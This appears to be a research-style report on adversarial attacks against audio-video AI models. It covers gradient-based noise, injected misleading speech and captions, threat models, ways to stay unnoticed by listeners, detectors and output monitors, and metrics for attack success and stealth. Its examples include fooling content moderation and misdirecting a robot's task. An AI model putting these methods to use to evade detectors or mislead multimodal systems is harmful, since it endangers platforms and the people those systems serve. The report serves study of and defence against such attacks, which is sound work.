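# The trade-off between effectiveness and stealth in adversarial perturbations of audio-video models

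## What are adversarial perturbations of sound and video?

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a recording that makes a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. Computer-vision researchers demonstrated the effect on deep neural networks in 2013, using changes to photographs that were too small for people to see. Speech researchers demonstrated it with altered voice recordings a few years later. Models that process a soundtrack and video frames together are a newer target. This report calls whoever makes the change the attacker, even if the purpose is harmless. The attacker usually wants the model to fail without anyone noticing why. A stronger change is generally more likely to make the model fail, but it is also easier to notice.

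### How an audio-video model works

To a computer, a soundtrack is a long list of numbers, called samples, and a video frame is a grid of pixels. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the processing in three steps. Each stream first passes through its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw samples or pixels into features, which are shorter lists of numbers that stand for what the stream contains. A fusion stage combines the features of both streams into one joint representation. An output stage turns that representation into a label, a sentence or some other result. With xₐ for the sound and xᵥ for the picture:

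zₐ = Eₐ(xₐ), zᵥ = Eᵥ(xᵥ), z = F(zₐ, zᵥ), y = g(z)

The output y depends on z, which depends on both the audio and the video. Changing the audio alone can therefore make an answer about the video wrong.

Several different products follow this outline. An event classifier picks one label for a clip, such as "dog barking", from a fixed set. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues studied how audio-visual models fail under attack. One of their attacks exploits the way neighbouring moments of a clip largely repeat each other. An audiovisual speech recogniser transcribes speech from the voice and the lips together, which helps in a noisy room. *DoubleHelix* (2026) is a recent example built on a large language model. A talking-head generator takes a portrait and a speech track and renders a video of that person speaking,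 so a successful attack spoils the video rather than producing a wrong label.

A multimodal large language model answers free-form questions about a clip. *Nemotron-Labs-Audio-Visual Flamingo* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model of this kind for videos up to 15 minutes long. The system converts the soundtrack to a single channel of 16,000 samples per second and computes a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands over time. An audio encoder processes the spectrogram in 30-second pieces, and a separate vision encoder turns the frames into compact features. Two small adaptor networks convert both sets of features into tokens, the units a language model uses to process text. The system orders the tokens by timestamp, which places sound and picture from the same moment next to each other. The language model processes the whole sequence and then the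 question, and writes an answer.

A model that takes in audio at 16,000 samples per second receives no frequencies above 8,000 hertz, while young listeners hear up to about 20,000. Its encoder also weights the remaining frequencies differently from the ear. Partly because of these differences, some changes to the sound affect the model without a listener noticing them, and others are obvious to a listener but barely affect the model.

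Designers also differ on how to fuse the two streams. *Separate First, Fuse Later* (2026) lists three common arrangements: placing one stream's tokens after the other's, using one stream's features to weight the other's (cross-modal attention), and interleaving the two streams, as Ghosh and colleagues do. It also warns that dense mixing lets one stream interfere with the other. Ghosh and colleagues cite an analysis in which the deeper layers of such models favour vision and suppress the audio representation, so the same amount of disturbance may have more effect in one stream than in the other.

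### Noise and intelligible content

Perturbations come in two families. The first is noise that the attacker computes from the model's gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each sample or pixel would affect the model's error. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) add such noise to the soundtrack and leave the picture and the question unchanged. They start from a small disturbance, follow the gradient one step at a time, and after each step bring the change to every sample back within the budget ε (the largest change allowed). The noise contains no words and acts on the model's internals. The attacker can target the audio encoder's features, the language model's attention to sound or picture, or the probability of the correct answer.

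The other family of perturbations adds intelligible content, such as speech mixed into the soundtrack or text laid over the frames. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) gives the example of a video of a cat. The model identifies the cat correctly until a synthetic voice or a caption names a horse, and then it answers "horse". The attacker needs no gradients. The model processes the added words correctly but gives them too much weight relative to the picture.

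A weak model can look robust to misleading speech. On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, misleading speech raised the share of answers that matched the attacker's choice from 17.7% to 60.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For PandaGPT, an older model, the share rose only from 25.3% to 25.8%. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this small change to PandaGPT's poor understanding of speech, which leaves it largely unaffected by what is said, whether accurate or misleading. If they are right, better speech understanding by itself makes a model more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

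Most attacks on audio-video models fall clearly into one family or the other, but the border is not perfectly sharp. Jain and colleagues' survey includes an audio attack that uses inaudible voice commands, which a machine decodes while people in the room hear nothing. The two families also have to be concealed differently. Noise has to stay below what people can perceive, or at least below what bothers them. People can usually understand any speech that a model can, so speech has to pass as something that belongs in the video.

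### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can access and knows, and what counts as success. Results obtained under different threat models are hard to compare, and the two studies above differ on almost every point.

| Choice | Hussain and colleagues | Chen and Ghadiyaram |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | Sound only | Sound, picture or both |
| Access to the model | White-box, with black-box tests on other models | Black-box |
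| Aim | Untargeted | Targeted |
| Reuse | One perturbation for all clips | Content chosen for each clip |
| Medium | Digital file | Digital file |

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients. Jain and colleagues note that researchers use this setting to find an upper bound on vulnerability, since few real attackers have that access to a commercial model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and either learns by trial and error or builds a perturbation on a different model and hopes that it transfers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows a component of the model, such as a public encoder that a company has built its product around.

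An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. The same success rate can therefore mean different things in different papers. Hussain and colleagues report the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong, while Chen and Ghadiyaram report the share of all answers that match the chosen target.

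Some attackers compute a separate perturbation for each clip, fitted to its sounds and images. Others compute a single perturbation from many training clips and apply it to recordings they have never analysed. The second approach is harder, but it suits an attacker who has to act on a live stream or thousands of uploads.

Attacks also differ in how they reach the model. In a digital attack, the model receives the altered file as the attacker made it, apart from any compression on the way. When a sound is played in a room, the loudspeaker, echo and background noise alter its fine structure before it reaches a microphone. Hussain and colleagues review earlier work which found that adversarial audio can remain effective despite these changes. They argue that their sound-only setting is the realistic one because a compromised microphone or a nearby speaker is enough to deliver the attack, while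 coordinated changes to several streams are difficult to arrange and easy to detect. Chen and Ghadiyaram's attacker avoids the coordination problem by editing the finished video, where adding a voice and a matching caption takes little extra effort.

### What counts as stealth

In its strictest sense, stealth means that a person who compares the original clip with the altered one cannot tell them apart. Much of the work on noise assumes this kind of stealth without testing it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, define adversarial attacks as imperceptible changes and write this condition as a limit ε on their size. Such a limit is easy to enforce, but whether it hides the change depends on the recording. For example, a faint hiss that stands out in a silent room disappears under traffic noise.

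In a looser sense, a perturbation is stealthy if people perceive it but find it unremarkable. Hussain and colleagues review an earlier attack that uses audible music to make speech-translation systems produce malicious translations. Added narration can also seem unremarkable. Chen and Ghadiyaram argue that speech is an inherent part of video, while overlaid text often looks added afterwards, and they do not require their injected speech to be inaudible. This kind of stealth depends on context even more than the strict kind does. For example, a voice-over that nobody questions in a travel film would be odd in security camera footage.

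Stealth can also mean that a detector does not flag the input. This is statistical stealth, whereas the first two senses are perceptual stealth, which concerns what people notice. One detection method, which Jain and colleagues describe as feature squeezing, smooths or coarsens the input slightly and compares the model's predictions before and after. A large difference suggests that the original prediction depended on fragile detail. Noise that no listener would hear can fail this test, while a clearly audible sentence can pass it because the words survive the smoothing, so neither kind of stealth guarantees the other.

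A monitor can also watch the outputs. Hussain and colleagues argue that this often exposes targeted attacks, because the specific malicious output they are meant to produce is conspicuous.

### Who needs to know the balance

Evaluators, who test models before and after release, need to know how noticeable an attack had to be to reach a high success rate. In one of Chen and Ghadiyaram's tests, misleading speech and text led Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to select the wrong task for a robot in 70% of cases. How worrying that is depends partly on whether a person nearby would have noticed the interference in time.

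Platforms that screen uploads automatically may have to worry about attacks that are obvious to people but that their software misses. When Chen and Ghadiyaram added speech that described harmful videos as safe, detection of the harmful content fell by about 18%. A human moderator would probably notice the voice-over, but most uploads never reach a moderator.

Someone who publishes a portrait or a speech may add noise to it so that a talking-head generator that takes it as input produces a distorted result. In this case the "attacker" is the person who wants protection. Stealth matters here for a different reason, which is that the audience must still find the recording pleasant to watch and hear. The perturbation must also survive purification, meaning compression, denoising or other processing that can remove it before the input reaches the model.

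### How much research covers sound and video together

Surveys list very little work on perturbing sound and video together. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal language models. Of these, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio and 4 specifically target video. Three pair audio with still images. Only one combines audio with video, and it is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger later causes the wrong behaviour. The table therefore contains no attack that perturbs both the sound and the moving picture of a finished recording. Part of the reason is that the survey excludes preprints and audio-visual classifiers, and so misses some of the most relevant work.

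*A Survey on Security Threats and Defenses for Audio-Visual Models* (Wen et al., 2025) aims to cover audio-visual models, but defines audio-visual tasks broadly enough to include audio, video and speech, so an attack labelled audio-visual may not involve both sound and picture. Jiang and colleagues devote separate chapters to attacks on image, video, audio and speech models. They note that attackers typically perturb one stream at a time, and that the interaction between perturbations of several streams "remains underexplored".

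More recent surveys show research on sound and research on video developing separately. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, treat audio models as a field of their own, with mature attacks and underdeveloped defences. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, acknowledge that much of the literature concerns models of images and text, but expect their concepts to carry over to audio and video. That is plausible for the general outline of encoders and fusion, but much less certain for stealth, because a limit on pixel changes is no guide to what people hear.

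The surveys also differ on the usual threat model. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most attacks assume white-box access or a task-specific set-up. Jain and colleagues later counted 36 black-box and 16 white-box works out of 65. Their survey includes many attacks that inject text and instructions and need no gradients, which probably explains much of the difference.

Researchers have only recently begun to study audio-video models directly. Hussain and colleagues compared their attack with five earlier ones and found that only one dealt with sound, video and language together, and it required control of several streams at once. They describe *SoundBreak*, from January 2026, as the first study of untargeted, sound-only attacks on such models. Jiang and colleagues note that attacks are also hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different models, with inconsistent metrics.

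## Why does a stronger perturbation succeed more often and show more?

An attacker who computes noise tries to maximise the model's error while keeping the change within the budget ε. The budget limits both how much error the attacker can cause and how loud or visible the change can become. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents an early software toolkit for such attacks, describes this trade-off.

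### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training and attacking both rely on a loss, L, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the recording to raise it. For classifiers that take in sound and picture, Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, set up the problem as follows, where M is the whole model, y* the correct answer, and δₐ and δᵥ the changes to the sound and the picture:

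maximise L(M(xₐ + δₐ, xᵥ + δᵥ), y*) subject to ‖δₐ‖ ≤ εₐ and ‖δᵥ‖ ≤ εᵥ

The double bars denote the size of a change, which most of this work measures as the largest change to any single sample or pixel. If the attacker sets one budget to zero, the model receives that stream unchanged. The audio budget εₐ is in units of amplitude and the video budget εᵥ is in units of brightness, so equal values do not make the two changes equally noticeable. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss on the chosen wrong answer.

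In the penalised form of the problem there is no fixed limit, and the attacker pays for distortion instead. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used this form for images:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is a loss that is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A larger weight c puts more emphasis on fooling the model and less on keeping the change small. Dividing the objective by c gives an equivalent problem, which is to minimise the loss plus 1/c times the distortion.

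Either form can trace a frontier if an evaluator runs the attack at a series of budgets or weights and plots success against distortion. Carlini and Wagner varied the weight c from 0.01 to 100 on images of handwritten digits. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but with more distortion than necessary. Varying the weight can miss parts of a frontier that bend inwards, which varying the budget ε would cover.

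The two forms also describe the same curve. Suppose an evaluator finds, for each clip, the smallest change that fools the model. The success rate at a given ε is then the share of clips whose smallest change is no larger than ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends sorting the clips by the size of that change and moving a threshold along the list as an efficient way to draw the whole curve.

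### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient of the loss to build an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Each sample moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change within the limit could raise it further. Even samples that barely affect the loss move by the full ε, because the limit applies to each sample separately and changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change. As a result, the noise stays at full strength throughout the clip, including the silences, where a listener is most likely to hear it.

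Real models curve, so the best direction at the original clip may be a poor one a short distance away. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The projection Π brings every sample back within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made projected gradient descent the usual test for defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

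Gradient methods can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small step helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They also found that one step does nearly as well as many when ε is small, and that the perturbation matches the original gradient less closely as ε grows. These experiments used small image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about large models that process sound.

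### Why a larger budget cannot hurt, and why measured curves still dip

Let L*(ε) be the highest loss that any change of size ε or less can produce. Every change that fits within ε = 0.001 also fits within ε = 0.002, so L*(0.002) is at least as high as L*(0.001). The same reasoning applies to the best achievable success rate. With separate budgets for audio (εₐ) and video (εᵥ), it holds when one budget grows and the other does not shrink. If the attacker raises εₐ and lowers εᵥ, neither set of permitted changes contains the other, and success may rise or fall.

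This applies to the best possible attack, but an experiment measures the attack that the optimiser found. With a larger budget, the optimiser may find a poor solution, and a one-step attack may overshoot a region where the model is wrong and land in one where it is right again. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats a success rate that falls as the budget rises as a sign that the attack is flawed.

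Two other causes can produce a dip even when the optimiser works well. First, many attacks maximise a stand-in for failure, such as the distance between clean and altered features, and a greater distance need not mean more wrong answers. Second, when an attacker fits one perturbation to a set of training clips, improvement is guaranteed only on those clips, but the published success rate is usually measured on others. Both causes could contribute to the uneven budget curve that Hussain and colleagues measured for their sound-only attack, which uses a stand-in loss and a shared perturbation. They attribute the unevenness to how the limit interacts with optimisation, and they found that success rates were sensitive to the random starting conditions. An evaluator who finds a dip can reuse the better result from the smaller budget, because the larger budget still permits that quieter perturbation.

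An attack with no limit on the size of its perturbation should always succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey. If sound is on a scale from −1 to 1, a budget of 1 lets an attacker cancel a known soundtrack completely. But an audio-video model might still answer correctly from the picture, so the success rate of a sound-only attack can level off below 100% as the budget grows.

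### A worked example

A simplified detector shows how changes too small to notice individually can add up. It multiplies each audio sample in a clip by a fixed weight, adds up the results and reports a dog barking if the total score is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. The clips last ten seconds at 16,000 samples per second, so each has 160,000 samples. All the test clips contain barking, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 8. A clip's score is its safety margin, the amount the score can fall before the detector misses the barking.

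The attacker wants to lower the score. Lowering each sample that has a positive weight by ε, and raising each sample that has a negative weight by ε, shifts the score by

ε × 0.01 × 160,000 = 1,600 ε

This is an instance of Goodfellow and colleagues' general result for linear models, in which the shift equals ε times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. A clip flips to "no bark" when the shift reaches the clip's margin. The table also gives the signal-to-noise ratio for a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, on a scale where full amplitude is 1.

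| ε | Shift in score | Clips that flip | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 2 | 25% | 32 dB |
| 0.0025 | 4 | 50% | 26 dB |
| 0.005 | 8 | 100% | 20 dB |

Each doubling of ε quadruples the energy of the noise, which makes it 6 dB louder. The first doubling flips another quarter of the clips and the second flips the remaining half. Increasing ε beyond 0.005 only makes the noise louder, since every clip has already flipped. How the success rate rises with ε depends on the spread of the margins. If most clips had margins close to 8, success would stay low over most of the range and then rise steeply.

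Random noise of the same loudness has almost no effect on the score. If each sample moves up or down by 0.0025 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is 0.0025 × 0.01 × √160,000, or about 0.01, and half the time it raises the score. Such noise would flip roughly one clip in 2,000, while the aligned noise would flip one in two. Random noise would need to be 400 times larger, or 52 dB louder, to produce a typical shift of 4. That would require an ε of 1, the full amplitude of the recording. Researchers can therefore learn little about how a model will behave under attack by testing it with random noise.

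### Where real networks depart from the example

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this linear detector. For a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, the one-step attack is provably the worst change within the limit. At ε = 0.25, it raised that model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of digits under the same attack.

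Later work found that networks behave much less smoothly than this suggests. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together. A strictly linear explanation would require an original image and its one-step adversarial version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the model's internal score for the target class changes mostly linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. The example is probably a fair guide to why small changes accumulate, but a poor way to predict exactly how much success a given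 ε will bring.

Audio models differ from the example in other ways too. Most first convert the samples to a spectrogram. Computing the energy in each band involves squaring, so the effect of a change depends on the sound already present. Some frequencies and moments also influence the answer far more than others, whereas the weights in the example are all the same size. A longer clip offers more samples to change, which makes the attack easier in the example. A model that averages its features over time may cancel this advantage, because it gives each moment less weight as the clip gets longer.

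### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

In the example, the attacker can succeed more often only by making the perturbation louder. Real attackers can also shift the whole frontier by finding an attack that succeeds more often at the same distortion, or equally often at less.

Better optimisation is the most direct way to make an attack succeed more often without a larger perturbation. Mądry and colleagues attacked a classifier that they had trained on small photographs to resist perturbations, always with an ε of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The classifier was right on 87.3% of unaltered images. Its accuracy dropped to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. The extra steps did not obviously make the change more visible, since the one-step attack already changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. Tian and Xu found a larger difference in an unprotected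 classifier of musical instruments that uses sound and picture. Attacking both streams cut accuracy from 88.5% to 15.4% with one step and to zero with the iterated attack. Attacking only the sound cut it to 50.0% with one step and 13.5% with the iterated attack. Accuracy fell to 6.7% when the sound-only attack used momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

The amount of distortion also depends on f, the quantity that the attacker optimises. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found that the worst produced three times as much distortion as the best. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier papers had recommended. Its gradient is almost zero near the original image and grows steeply further away, so no single weight c suits the whole search. If c is large enough to start the search, it is so large later on that the search does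 too little to limit distortion. With a better f, their attacks succeeded every time and, on two of their three measures, needed two to ten times less distortion than the best earlier attacks. In audio, a reduction of that size would make the added noise 6 to 20 dB quieter.

With audio-video models, an attacker also chooses which part of the model to disturb. Hussain and colleagues tried several targets inside VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos. Noise that lowered the probability of the correct answer turned 10.3% of correct answers wrong, at a signal-to-noise ratio of −11.5 dB. Noise that disturbed the audio encoder's features turned 89.1% wrong at −1.8 dB. Targeting the encoder therefore improved both success and stealth, with noise almost 10 dB quieter, although that noise still carried more energy than the original sound. Combining all the targets traded stealth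 for success, raising the success rate to 96.0% but lowering the ratio to −6.2 dB.

Attacking the encoder may work better partly because it is faster. With longer optimisation, the attack on the answer's probability reached 93.2%. Hussain and colleagues give only one distortion figure for each target, so it is unclear how loud the noise was in the longer runs.

The trade-off also depends on the attacker's knowledge of the model, because an attacker without access to the model's gradients has to use another model's. Mądry and colleagues ran their seven-step attack with gradients from an independently trained copy of the same classifier. Accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the attack used the classifier's own gradients. Zhang and colleagues trained eight audio-visual classifiers and computed one-step perturbations on one of them. The attack succeeded in up to 78.3% of cases on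 that model and in an average of 31.7% on the other seven. Hiding random stretches of the clip while computing the gradients raised the average by up to 13.8 percentage points without a larger perturbation budget.

An attacker who lacks knowledge of the target model can also compensate with a stronger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's method has a setting that makes the search continue until the model is confidently wrong. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on an attack competition, high-confidence perturbations are often larger and transfer better to other models. The attacker regains some success on the unknown model, but the perturbation is easier to notice.

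### What makes the balance worse

Some attackers face constraints that worsen the trade-off, such as needing a single perturbation for all clips. In the worked example, a single perturbation is as effective as one made for each clip, because the weights are the same for all clips. In a real network, the gradient depends on the clip, so a change that suits one recording only partly fits another. If a quarter of the samples move in the wrong direction, they cancel the effect of another quarter and halve the shift in the score. The attacker then needs twice the ε, or 6 dB more noise, to get the same result.

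Hussain and colleagues' shared perturbation lasts ten seconds (160,000 samples, as in the example) and repeats for longer clips. The combined attack, fitted to videos of everyday scenes, changed 96.0% of correct answers to wrong ones on other clips from the same collection, but 13.8% on a collection of musical performances. A perturbation fitted to the musical clips worked well on that collection and had almost no effect on the everyday scenes, so the musical clips are not simply harder to attack.

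Playing the sound in a room creates a similar problem, because it can alter the fine pattern of ups and downs that separates computed noise from random noise. Hussain and colleagues did not test their attack by playing it in a room. A perturbation that has to work in many rooms, like one that has to work on many clips, is a compromise, so the attacker will generally need to make it louder.

Finally, making a model give a chosen wrong answer takes a larger change than making it give any wrong answer. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest change that achieves the first can never be smaller than the smallest change that achieves the second. Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, using attacks that always succeeded. The average distortion was 0.32 for any wrong label, 0.96 for a label chosen at random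 and 2.22 for the hardest label they tried. The random label therefore required about 10 dB more distortion than an arbitrary error, and the hardest label about 17 dB more.

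## How are attack success and stealth measured?

Carlini and Wagner could rank their attacks by distortion alone because all of them succeeded every time. Most comparisons are harder, since success and distortion both vary and researchers define each in several ways. Their choice of definition can change which attack looks better.

### Counting wrong answers

The success rate that Hussain and colleagues report is a flip rate:

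flip rate = clips correct before and wrong after ÷ clips correct before

Chen and Ghadiyaram measure their target rate both before and after the attack, because a model sometimes gives the target answer by mistake without being attacked. WorldSense questions have four options, and the target is picked at random from the three wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answers 48.7% of the unaltered questions correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, 17.1% of its answers would match the target, and the measured rate is 17.7%. On visual questions in MMA-Bench, which has 49 possible labels, the rate before the attack is zero. A target rate of 20% after the attack would therefore show almost no effect on WorldSense but a real one on MMA-Bench.

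Other researchers report the accuracy drop, which is accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it, in percentage points. An invented set of ten clips shows how much results can differ under the three definitions.

| Clips | Answer before the attack | Answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 3, 4 | Correct | Target |
| 5, 6, 7 | Correct | Another wrong answer |
| 8 | Target | Target |
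| 9 | Another wrong answer | Another wrong answer |
| 10 | Another wrong answer | Correct |

Of the seven answers that were correct before the attack, five became wrong, so the flip rate is 71%. Three of the ten answers match the target after the attack, compared with one before, so the target rate is 30%, which is 20 points above the clean rate. Accuracy falls 40 points, from 70% to 30%. It would have fallen 50 points if clip 10 had not become correct by luck.

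Papers do not always make clear which definition of attack success rate they use. *The Power of Decaying Steps*, on attacks against image models, reports a test in which accuracy falls from 47.3% to 37.2%, and lists the 10.1-point difference as the attack success rate. The flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, must be at least 21% in that test (10.1/47.3).

A lower target rate does not always mean more correct answers. Chen and Ghadiyaram compared two versions of a model on the same attacked questions. One version gave the target answer to 924 questions. The other version answered 107 of these differently, but only 59 of those 107 answers were correct.

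*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark for image attacks, reports accuracy under attack instead of the success rate. Counting changed predictions fairly across several models requires images that all of the models classify correctly, and each added model can shrink that set. Accuracy under attack does not have this requirement, but it is informative only when reported with accuracy on unaltered inputs.

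Averaging attack success over several models can hide the difference between models the attacker has access to and models it does not. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages success over eight image classifiers, including the one used to compute the perturbation. Projected gradient descent averages 32% in this test. If it always succeeded on the classifier used to compute the perturbation, its average on the other seven would be about 22%.

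To score free-form descriptions of videos, Hussain and colleagues use a language model that compares each description with reference information and judges it correct or incorrect. All seven versions of their attack scored between 42% and 59% on this task, compared with 10% to 96% on multiple-choice questions. Long descriptions may be easier to disrupt, but some of the changed verdicts may also be borderline ones that would have changed without an attack. An evaluator could check this by running the same test with harmless noise. Simple text matching can also produce errors. In one of Chen and Ghadiyaram's tests, 9 of 100 replies to unaltered clips were counted as wrong because they contained no recognisable answer.

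### Scoring transcripts and generated video

For speech recognisers, the usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose an attack makes a model transcribe "turn the lights off in the hall" as "turn the light on in hall". Two substitutions and one deletion in seven words give a word error rate of 43%. An evaluator has to choose a threshold to turn error rates into a success rate, and this attack succeeds if the threshold is 30% but fails if it is 50%. Changing only "off" to "on" would reverse the meaning at an error rate of just 14%. Insertions can also push the rate above 100%, so a few very long transcripts can dominate an average. Hussain and colleagues report how much the error rate rises above that of the clean recording, which removes the recogniser's ordinary mistakes. In a targeted attack, the evaluator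 compares the transcript with the attacker's phrase, and a low error rate means success.

A talking-head generator outputs a video, which can't be marked right or wrong like an answer. *SyncBreaker* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect portraits and speech from such generators, measures lip synchronisation with a network called SyncNet, which compares mouth movements with the speech at a range of time offsets. The confidence score is high if one offset matches much better than the rest. A successful attack lowers the score, but there is no natural threshold for success. Videos made from unprotected inputs averaged 6.01 on one test set and 6.96 on the other, so each score has to be compared with the baseline for its own test set. The study also measures how far points around the mouth move from their positions in the video made from unprotected inputs.

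A low synchronisation score can have a trivial cause. *SyncBreaker* points out that very noisy audio can weaken mouth movement simply because little usable speech remains. Random noise at the same loudness would be a good control for this. Damage to the picture is also separate from damage to the lip movements, since one image attack in the paper's comparison heavily changed how the frames looked but lowered the confidence score only from 6.01 to 4.87.

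### Measuring changes to sound

Most measures of audio stealth compare the original sound x with the altered sound x + δ. Root mean square (RMS) measures average level.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Stealthier if |
|---|---|---|
| Peak level | 20 log₁₀(peak of δ ÷ peak of x) | Lower |
| SNR | 10 log₁₀(energy of x ÷ energy of δ) | Higher |
| Scale-invariant SNR | 10 log₁₀(energy of s ÷ energy of x + δ − s), where s is x scaled to fit x + δ as closely as possible | Higher |
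| PESQ | Standard model of hearing, from about 1 to 4.6 | Higher |
| RMS increase | RMS of x + δ, minus RMS of x | Lower |
| Spectral shift | Change in how energy spreads over frequencies | Lower |
| Target recall | Share of the target words that a speech recogniser transcribes | Lower |

The peak level depends on only one sample in each signal. A single click and a continuous hiss can have the same peak level, and one slammed door in the original makes loud noise elsewhere in the clip look quiet. *SyncBreaker* limits the peak level to −30 dB, which means that the largest change is at most 3.2% of the original's peak. This is not the same as an SNR of 30 dB. If C is the ratio of a signal's peak to its RMS level, in decibels, then

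SNR = C(δ) − C(x) − peak level

Speech has high peaks and long quiet stretches, so its C is usually larger than that of steady noise, and the SNR comes out below 30 dB. The measured SNR averaged 24.9 dB on audiobook recordings and 26.5 dB on clips of people talking.

The ratio of the perturbation's energy to the original signal's energy is 10^(−SNR/10), with SNR in dB. The perturbation has 1% of the original's energy at 20 dB, the same energy at 0 dB, and about 1.5 times as much at −1.8 dB.

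SNR averages over the whole clip and treats all frequencies alike, so noise hidden under music gets the same score as the same noise in a silence. SNR can also be low when nobody can hear the change. For example, flipping the sign of every sample in a mono waveform gives an SNR of −6 dB, but the clip sounds the same. Scale-invariant SNR is unaffected by this flip, but also by a doubling of the volume, which any listener would notice.

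Hussain and colleagues use the scale-invariant version, which suits their method because they rescale the mixed sound before the model receives it. They describe an attack at −1.8 dB as having low perceptual distortion. Noise at that level is not quiet, although it might pass as part of the scene. They also apply LPIPS, a similarity measure developed for photographs, to spectrogram images of the sound. The resulting distance is low, at 0.08, but it is weak evidence about what people hear because the measure was developed for photographs.

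PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is a telephone-industry standard that compares two recordings using a model of the ear. PESQ and SNR can move in opposite directions. One attack in the *SyncBreaker* comparison had an SNR of 22.4 dB and a PESQ of 1.58 on audiobooks. On clips of people talking, its SNR was worse (19.3 dB) but its PESQ was better (2.10). PESQ was not designed for music or street noise and is a poor guide to either. Both measures need the recordings to line up in time, so Zhang and colleagues leave them out for an attack that inserts a short sound before the speech, which shifts everything after it.

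The RMS increase suits added speech, but it depends on how loud the original is. Adding a voice with an RMS level of 0.05 to an equally loud clip raises the level by 0.021. Adding the same voice to a clip four times as loud raises it by only 0.006. This partly matches human hearing, because a loud background masks a voice. But if the background is loud only in the first half of the clip, the voice will still be obvious in the second half.

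Chen and Ghadiyaram also use three measures of the character of the sound. Spectral entropy describes how evenly energy spreads over time and frequency. Spectral flatness is near 1 for hiss and near 0 for a pure tone. The third measure is how much the features from CLAP, a model that links sounds with text, vary over the clip. These measures can disagree. For example, repeating a phrase four times produced the largest change in flatness of any setting but the smallest change in the CLAP measure. Chen and Ghadiyaram also average the changes over all clips before taking the absolute value, so an attack that raises the entropy of half the clips and lowers that of the rest could appear to change nothing.

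Target recall is easier to interpret. Chen and Ghadiyaram run the altered soundtrack through Whisper, a speech recogniser, and count how many words of the target's name appear in the transcript. False matches are rare, since these words appear for at most 0.2% of clips with clean soundtracks. The measure shows whether a machine can make out the words, but a person may notice a voice without understanding it. Target recall may also track attack success more closely than stealth, because the attacked model may fail to process the same speech that Whisper fails to transcribe. Hussain and colleagues list the audio encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the models under attack, as similar in style to Whisper's.

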